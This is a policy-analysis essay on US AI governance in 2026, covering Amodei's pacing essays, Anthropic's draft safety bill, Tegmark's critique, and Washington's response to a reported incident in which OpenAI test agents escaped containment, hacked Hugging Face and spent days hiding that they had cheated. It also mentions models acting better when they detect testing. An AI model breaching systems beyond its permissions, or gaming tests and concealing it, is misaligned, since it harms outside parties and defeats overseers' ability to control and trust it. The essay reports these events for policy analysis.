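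By June 2026, Amodei thought Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had proved that the most advanced models posed real risks to cybersecurity. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed rules like those the Federal Aviation Administration uses to certify aircraft. Independent testers would check every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests revealed unacceptable risks.

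In the same essay he restated the entente in more detail. Members would share chips, coordinate safety rules, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. Less naturally aligned countries could join if they met the coalition's standards. He still thought a lead in AI could be decisive, and compared a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

On June 12, a day after the essay appeared, the Commerce Department ordered Amodei's company, Anthropic, to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Restricting foreigners in general fits badly with a plan to share AI among allies.

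Amodei's position changed most in September, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. One of his reasons was how fast AI had advanced since about that summer. He promised that progress would still seem fast, so the slowdown may be closer to January's slight moderation than to a halt. But in January he had wanted export controls to create the buffer first, and by September there was little sign that they had. Either he believed the real lead was longer than public tests suggested, or his worry about AI itself had grown relative to his worry about China.

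People who wanted to race noticed the tension. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sided with Trump, who was posting that week about winning the race. But Amodei still held that China must not lead. In November he followed the essay with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed principles for legislation and listed steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily.

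### The draft bill

On October 16, between the two essays, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, 2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The department would then have to ask a judge to block the release (Neely, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release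 blocks*, 2026).

| | What the government could stop | What it would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | Chips and chip-making equipment for adversaries | Who the buyer is |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Chips for China, including the H20 | Who the buyer is |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Chips, chip-making tools and data centers for China, but no American model yet | Who the buyer is |
| Amodei, June 2026 | The release of a model, even after the fact | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas, after independent tests |
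| Draft bill, October 2026 | The release or use of a model | A foreseeable, imminent risk of the size given above, from one of three causes |

Under Amodei's strategy, the government needs a good deal of evidence of harm to stop an American model but none to stop a chip sale, because blocking the sale doesn't reduce the coalition's lead. The bill sets a higher bar for blocking a model than Amodei's June essay did. It drops automated AI research from the list of dangers and adds the word "imminent". If a model broke out of its developer's control and did a few million dollars of damage, the government could not block it on that ground alone. Officials would have to persuade a judge that something far worse was about to happen.

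Safety advocates objected strongly. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. The draft would also override some state laws, which Anthropic had asked Congress in June not to do without a "rigorous" federal law, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. Anthropic called the draft's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

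Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said that the draft left out some of what the company wanted and that the pacing ideas were too new to put into legal language. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that a bill need not contain everything its sponsor wants, but thought this one was a bad place to start negotiating.

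### Tegmark's objection

The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against uncontrolled AI, rejects the whole strategy. He argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that it is against America's own security interests, whatever one thinks of China. The strategy requires somebody to build AGI quickly, and AGI could soon lead to superintelligence. Nobody knows how to control a system far smarter than people, and developers are improving AI faster than they are learning to control it. If the winner cannot control what it builds, everybody loses, whichever country builds it first. Tegmark calls this a suicide race rather than an arms race, because the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser.

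His alternative is "tool AI", meaning powerful systems that people can control and use for particular purposes, such as curing diseases. He thinks the United States and China could each forbid uncontrollable AI at home for selfish reasons, since neither government wants to lose power to a machine. They could then press other countries to do the same.

The disagreement is partly about which alternative to compare winning with. Let c be the chance that whoever builds superintelligence keeps control of it, W the value of controlling it, and X the harm to everybody if control is lost. If X is ten times W, building it first is better than nobody building it only if c is above about 91%, by the same arithmetic as in Goldstein and Salib's footrace.

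Amodei compares coming first with coming second. If China builds it and keeps control, the United States suffers some loss Y, and if China loses control, everybody suffers X. If both countries have the same chance c of keeping control, coming first is better by c(W + Y), which is positive even when c is tiny. So the race can be a terrible bet, as Tegmark argues, and losing it can still be worse, as Amodei argues. It then matters a great deal whether China would stop. Amodei sees no way to enforce an agreement, while Tegmark thinks China would stop largely out of self-interest.

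The best reply to Tegmark is that c depends on what developers do. In his November essay, Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that whether people lose control depends on how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can see what is happening inside the model, and whether it holds the model back when something looks wrong. A careful developer with time to spare could have a much higher c than a hurried one. Amodei also argues that today's models have complicated, humanlike personalities, which makes the old theory that a machine would single-mindedly seek power less convincing.

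I find this reply persuasive against the claim that control is impossible, but it does not justify a fast race. Amodei himself reports that models sometimes recognize when they are being tested and behave better, which makes c hard to measure. Hurrying also lowers c. His reply therefore works only if the coalition has a real buffer and uses it, and by calling for pacing he concedes part of Tegmark's point. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, found a related problem in the pacing essay, where Amodei warns that AI could escape human control. Bauschard asks why the United States should expect to stay in charge of AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh everything else.

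### Anthropic's interest in the strategy

Anthropic would profit from much of what Amodei recommends. Under the entente, democracies rely on private companies to scale up quickly, and export controls hold back Chinese developers whose cheap models compete with Claude. The news site The Decoder notes that Anthropic has a $200 million Pentagon contract and that critics accuse it of stoking fear to limit competition. A company in the lead may also welcome a slowdown for everyone, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace.

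That suspicion is reasonable, but Sam Altman and Elon Musk also welcomed the pacing proposal, and they would gain less from freezing the companies' current ranking. Anthropic also pays for some of its caution. Amodei says its filters for blocking help with biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. The draft bill is better evidence for the critics, because it concerns the government's power to stop Anthropic's own products. Neely observes that companies that write their own rules tend to choose standards they can meet.

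## What Washington did after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

Two works from 2025 predicted how people would justify continuing AI development after an AI went wrong. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt superintelligence development worldwide, expected AI companies to respond to a disaster by asking to build defensive AI faster. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April, imagines officials who receive evidence that an American company's best model is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. In one ending they continue because China is close behind, and in the other they slow down. Events can hardly prove the scenario wrong because it allows for either decision, but it does predict the reason officials would give for continuing.

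### The breach

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts freely available AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, and with no person directing them, they broke in to get the answers. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls it the first publicly known incident of its kind.

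Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, later told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. Agents also spent days trying to hide that they had cheated on the test.

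The agents did little damage. They reached a limited set of internal data and some credentials, which Hugging Face revoked. More worryingly, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agents had done until Hugging Face publicly described the attack about a week later, and at least one of the models was more capable than anything OpenAI had released.

Some people doubted that the incident meant much. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, and John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, pointed out that investors take stories about dangerous models to mean that the models are powerful. But Soares told the Associated Press that people should take the incident as a "warning shot to not make them smarter" (ABC News, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, 2026).

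### What the companies asked for

Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction has not come true so far. On September 9, OpenAI said it was lobbying Congress for mandatory safety requirements and wanted global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities", according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Days later, Amodei called for a slower pace. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also scaled back his company's development, writing in a post that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" (quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

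The breach was probably only one of the reasons for these statements, which came at least seven weeks later. In the same week as OpenAI's statement, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned, warning that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction.

Hugging Face, the victim, came closest to requesting defensive AI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council that his team had tried to defend itself with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the team used an open Chinese model instead. This is a good argument for giving defenders access to capable models, but it does not require anyone to build new ones faster. Yudkowsky and Soares were also writing about a disaster, which would create a much greater need for an emergency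 defense program than one company's loss of a few credentials.

### Bills in Congress

Many members of Congress saw AI as a race before the breach. At a Senate hearing in June, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said that no contest mattered more for America's future than beating China in AI (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). Some members were also already working on safety. On June 25, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would make companies disclose significant AI risks and incidents.

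On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) describes its main provisions. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order developers to shut down any system judged capable of "catastrophic harm". Companies would also have to report incidents and preserve the evidence.

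A power to stop a model counts as a slowdown in this report, although the government would rarely use this one. Neither this power nor the duty to report incidents would have helped much in July, because both depend on the developer knowing that something has gone wrong. Preserved records would at least have helped investigators afterwards.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, followed on September 3 with the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write security standards for organizations that use AI agents. The standards would cover tamper-proof logs of agents' actions and up-to-date inventories of the agents on a network. They would be voluntary for most organizations, but the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them, according to *New bill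 cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026). Companies such as Palo Alto Networks and GoDaddy support the bill. It mainly targets companies that deploy agents, but the July breach began in a developer's own test.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed that the Federal Trade Commission create independent bodies to vet companies that sell AI agents. Sabin noted at the time that AI bills had made little progress in Congress that session.

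Interest grew in Congress in the second week of September, after Coxon resigned. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, with Representative Greg Casar of Texas as the House sponsor. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI, and Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies information about its models. Hawley and Van Hollen both cited the breach, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

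The most promising effort was a bipartisan safety bill that Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were negotiating. Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, could bring it to a vote. People familiar with the talks told the news site Semafor that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill, and that it was the only realistic chance of passing AI safety legislation before the midterm elections. Klobuchar promised "commonsense guardrails", but the bill did not become law before the midterms.

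None of the other bills appears to have become law by early December either, and any that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January will lapse. In California, Governor Newsom had signed two AI laws by September 10, neither of which requires a kill switch. Under one, independent organizations will assess the risks of new frontier models. The other sets up a registry of AI auditors.

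### The argument over China at the Senate hearing

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI" on September 30. Altman declined an invitation to testify. Hawley wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause, saying "if you break it, you pay for it". Such liability is a safeguard that doesn't require developers to slow down.

The senators disagreed about what China would do if the United States became more careful. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, thought policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down could put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not accept similar limits. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, supported stronger safeguards but opposed pausing development, because "if we pause, we're not going to see China pause".

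Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, questioned what he called "this whole China hypothesis". He asked why a government that severely restricts the internet and social media would let rogue agents loose in an economy and society it controls so tightly.

Ernst and Gallego could both be right. Beijing may well insist on controlling agents inside China, for the reason Gallego gave, and still refuse to pause developing more capable models. Two weeks before the hearing, China's Foreign Ministry had criticized calls for a slowdown. Gallego's point weakens the case against domestic guardrails, because American companies would lose less ground by following strict rules on agents if their Chinese competitors had to follow strict rules too. It is a much weaker reply to someone who opposes a long pause.

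After the breach, Peters and Ernst still made the argument about China, much as senators had in June, but neither concluded that the country should develop AI faster. Peters presented China as one side of a dilemma, and Ernst wanted more safeguards alongside continued development. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of the AI testing organization Apollo Research, told them that recent incidents were "our warning shots" and that the country might not be so lucky next time.

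### The safety caucus and the voters

Twenty-six members of the House announced an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on November 19. The caucus will arrange expert briefings after incidents and promote bipartisan bills. Moran leads it with two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer. Their press release cited the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's disclosure that its own models had also escaped tests and broken into other organizations' systems. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, found it notable that seven of the founders were Republicans, given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. The caucus cannot pass legislation, and it promises "targeted" solutions that will not endanger innovation.

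The press release also cited midterm polling in which more than half of American voters considered AI a major issue and 43% trusted neither party to manage it. These questions did not require voters to choose between slowing AI down and staying ahead of China, so the answers cannot show whether mentioning China makes a slowdown less popular. They also do not show that voters were worried about rogue AI, since many Americans were angry during the campaign about what data centers were doing to farmland, water supplies and electricity bills.

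### Trump's answer

Trump had already signed an executive order in June creating a voluntary framework for the federal government to vet the most advanced models for national-security risks, for up to a month before release. In August the White House outlined the framework to a handful of companies but did not publish the details. CNAS wanted the administration to extend the order to powerful models that companies use internally, since the breach involved one.

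The White House first responded to the breach by saying it was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*). In early September, American officials urged other members of the G20 group of large economies to take a hands-off approach to regulating AI.

On September 13, the day after Amodei called for a slower pace, a reporter in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump replied that the United States was leading China and said, "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He acknowledged that "we can put guardrails", but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were bringing up "things that won't happen". According to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026), he also said that winning would help deal with the risks.

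This is close to the ending of *AI 2027* in which officials carry on. But those officials take the evidence of danger seriously and continue because they fear China, while Trump mostly denied that the danger was real. This matters because a worse accident might change the mind of an official who thinks the danger is imaginary, while one who already believes in it and continues anyway would need some assurance about China to change course.

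Trump also argued that the government needed no new powers. On September 14 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that his administration already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies (Scribner 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). Ten days later he posted that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department.

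His administration has used its existing powers. The Pentagon had earlier labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and stalled the release of its Mythos model. But prosecutors usually act after the harm is done, and they would struggle with a case like the July breach. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told Hawley's subcommittee that criminal laws traditionally depend on proving human intent, which is difficult when an AI acts by itself.

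### The alert channel with China

While Trump was rejecting guardrails in public, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was negotiating with China. Before Xi Jinping's visit to the White House on September 24, Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Late on September 25, the White House announced that the countries would set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

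*Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, confirms both the dialogue and the channel. It calls the subject AI throughout, although the White House said both sides had agreed to call it super intelligence.

The two presidents described the visit differently. Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Xi said that AI must always remain "under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) interpreted Xi's words as some openness to setting boundaries, but they commit China to very little. Trump's claim about China's position had some basis, since Beijing had also rejected a slowdown.

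An alert channel is compatible with a race because it does not require either country to delay anything. It could still prevent a disaster. If the agents in July had broken into a Chinese bank instead of an American startup, Beijing might have mistaken the intrusion for an attack by the US government. A quick, credible warning could have stopped China from retaliating. The channel would be much less useful if, as in July, the developer learned of the break-in from the victim.

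At the UN the day before the summit, Amodei had proposed a more ambitious plan. Governments would start with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Trump and Xi agreed to an alert channel but announced no means of verification.

On November 10, Bessent described the dialogue in more detail. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He said the aim was partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also said nobody should have illusions about the differences between the countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

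Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. President Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement covers a company that loses control of its models during a test.

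AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that in the same interview Bessent called America's technological lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. Yudkowsky and Soares expected AI companies to make a similar argument, but here a government official made it, and the danger he had in mind came from Chinese models.

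### Which responses came from the breach

| Response | Type | Status | Connection to the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Guardrails | Introduced June 25 | Came before it |
| Executive order on vetting models | Guardrails, with a possible delay of up to a month | Signed in June | Came before it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Slowdown | Introduced July 23 | Strong |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Guardrails | Introduced September 3 | Strong |
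| Sanders and Casar's bill | Slowdown | Announced in September | Partial |
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune's talks | Guardrails | No law before the midterms | Weak, since the resignation was the main motive |
| Hawley's investigation and hearing | Possible guardrails | Hearing held September 30 | Strong |
| House safety caucus | Guardrails | Formed November 19 | Strong |
| Alert channel with China | Diplomacy | Agreed in September | Plausible |
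| "Super intelligence" dialogue | Diplomacy | Agreed in September | Weak, since AI was already on the agenda |
| Agreement on military decisions | Diplomacy | Agreed in November | None apparent |

None of the responses in the table counts as acceleration. Washington does not appear to have started a government project, spent more on AI development or repealed any rules because of the breach, although Aschenbrenner had expected demonstrations of this kind to push it toward a Manhattan Project. Trump's refusal to add guardrails left the existing policy in place. On November 16, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. But it acted amid allegations of Chinese spying at Nvidia, which Beijing calls a smear, and export controls count as neither acceleration nor a slowdown.

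The Kill Switch Act has one of the clearest links to the breach, but Moran and Lieu had probably begun writing it earlier, since few lawmakers could write such a bill in two days. The breach gave them a good opportunity to introduce it.

The alert channel is the hardest of these steps to link to the breach. Trump had invited Xi to Washington in May (CSIS, *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China*), and Fudan University (2026) credited their meeting in Beijing that month with moving AI into a more practical dialogue between the two governments. The leaders would probably have discussed AI in September even without the breach. But the breach makes a channel specifically for incidents easier to explain, because experts responded to it in July by calling for more dialogue between the United States and China. Bessent may have had the breach in mind, but he could also have been thinking of Chinese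 hackers or of the warnings from Coxon and Amodei that month.
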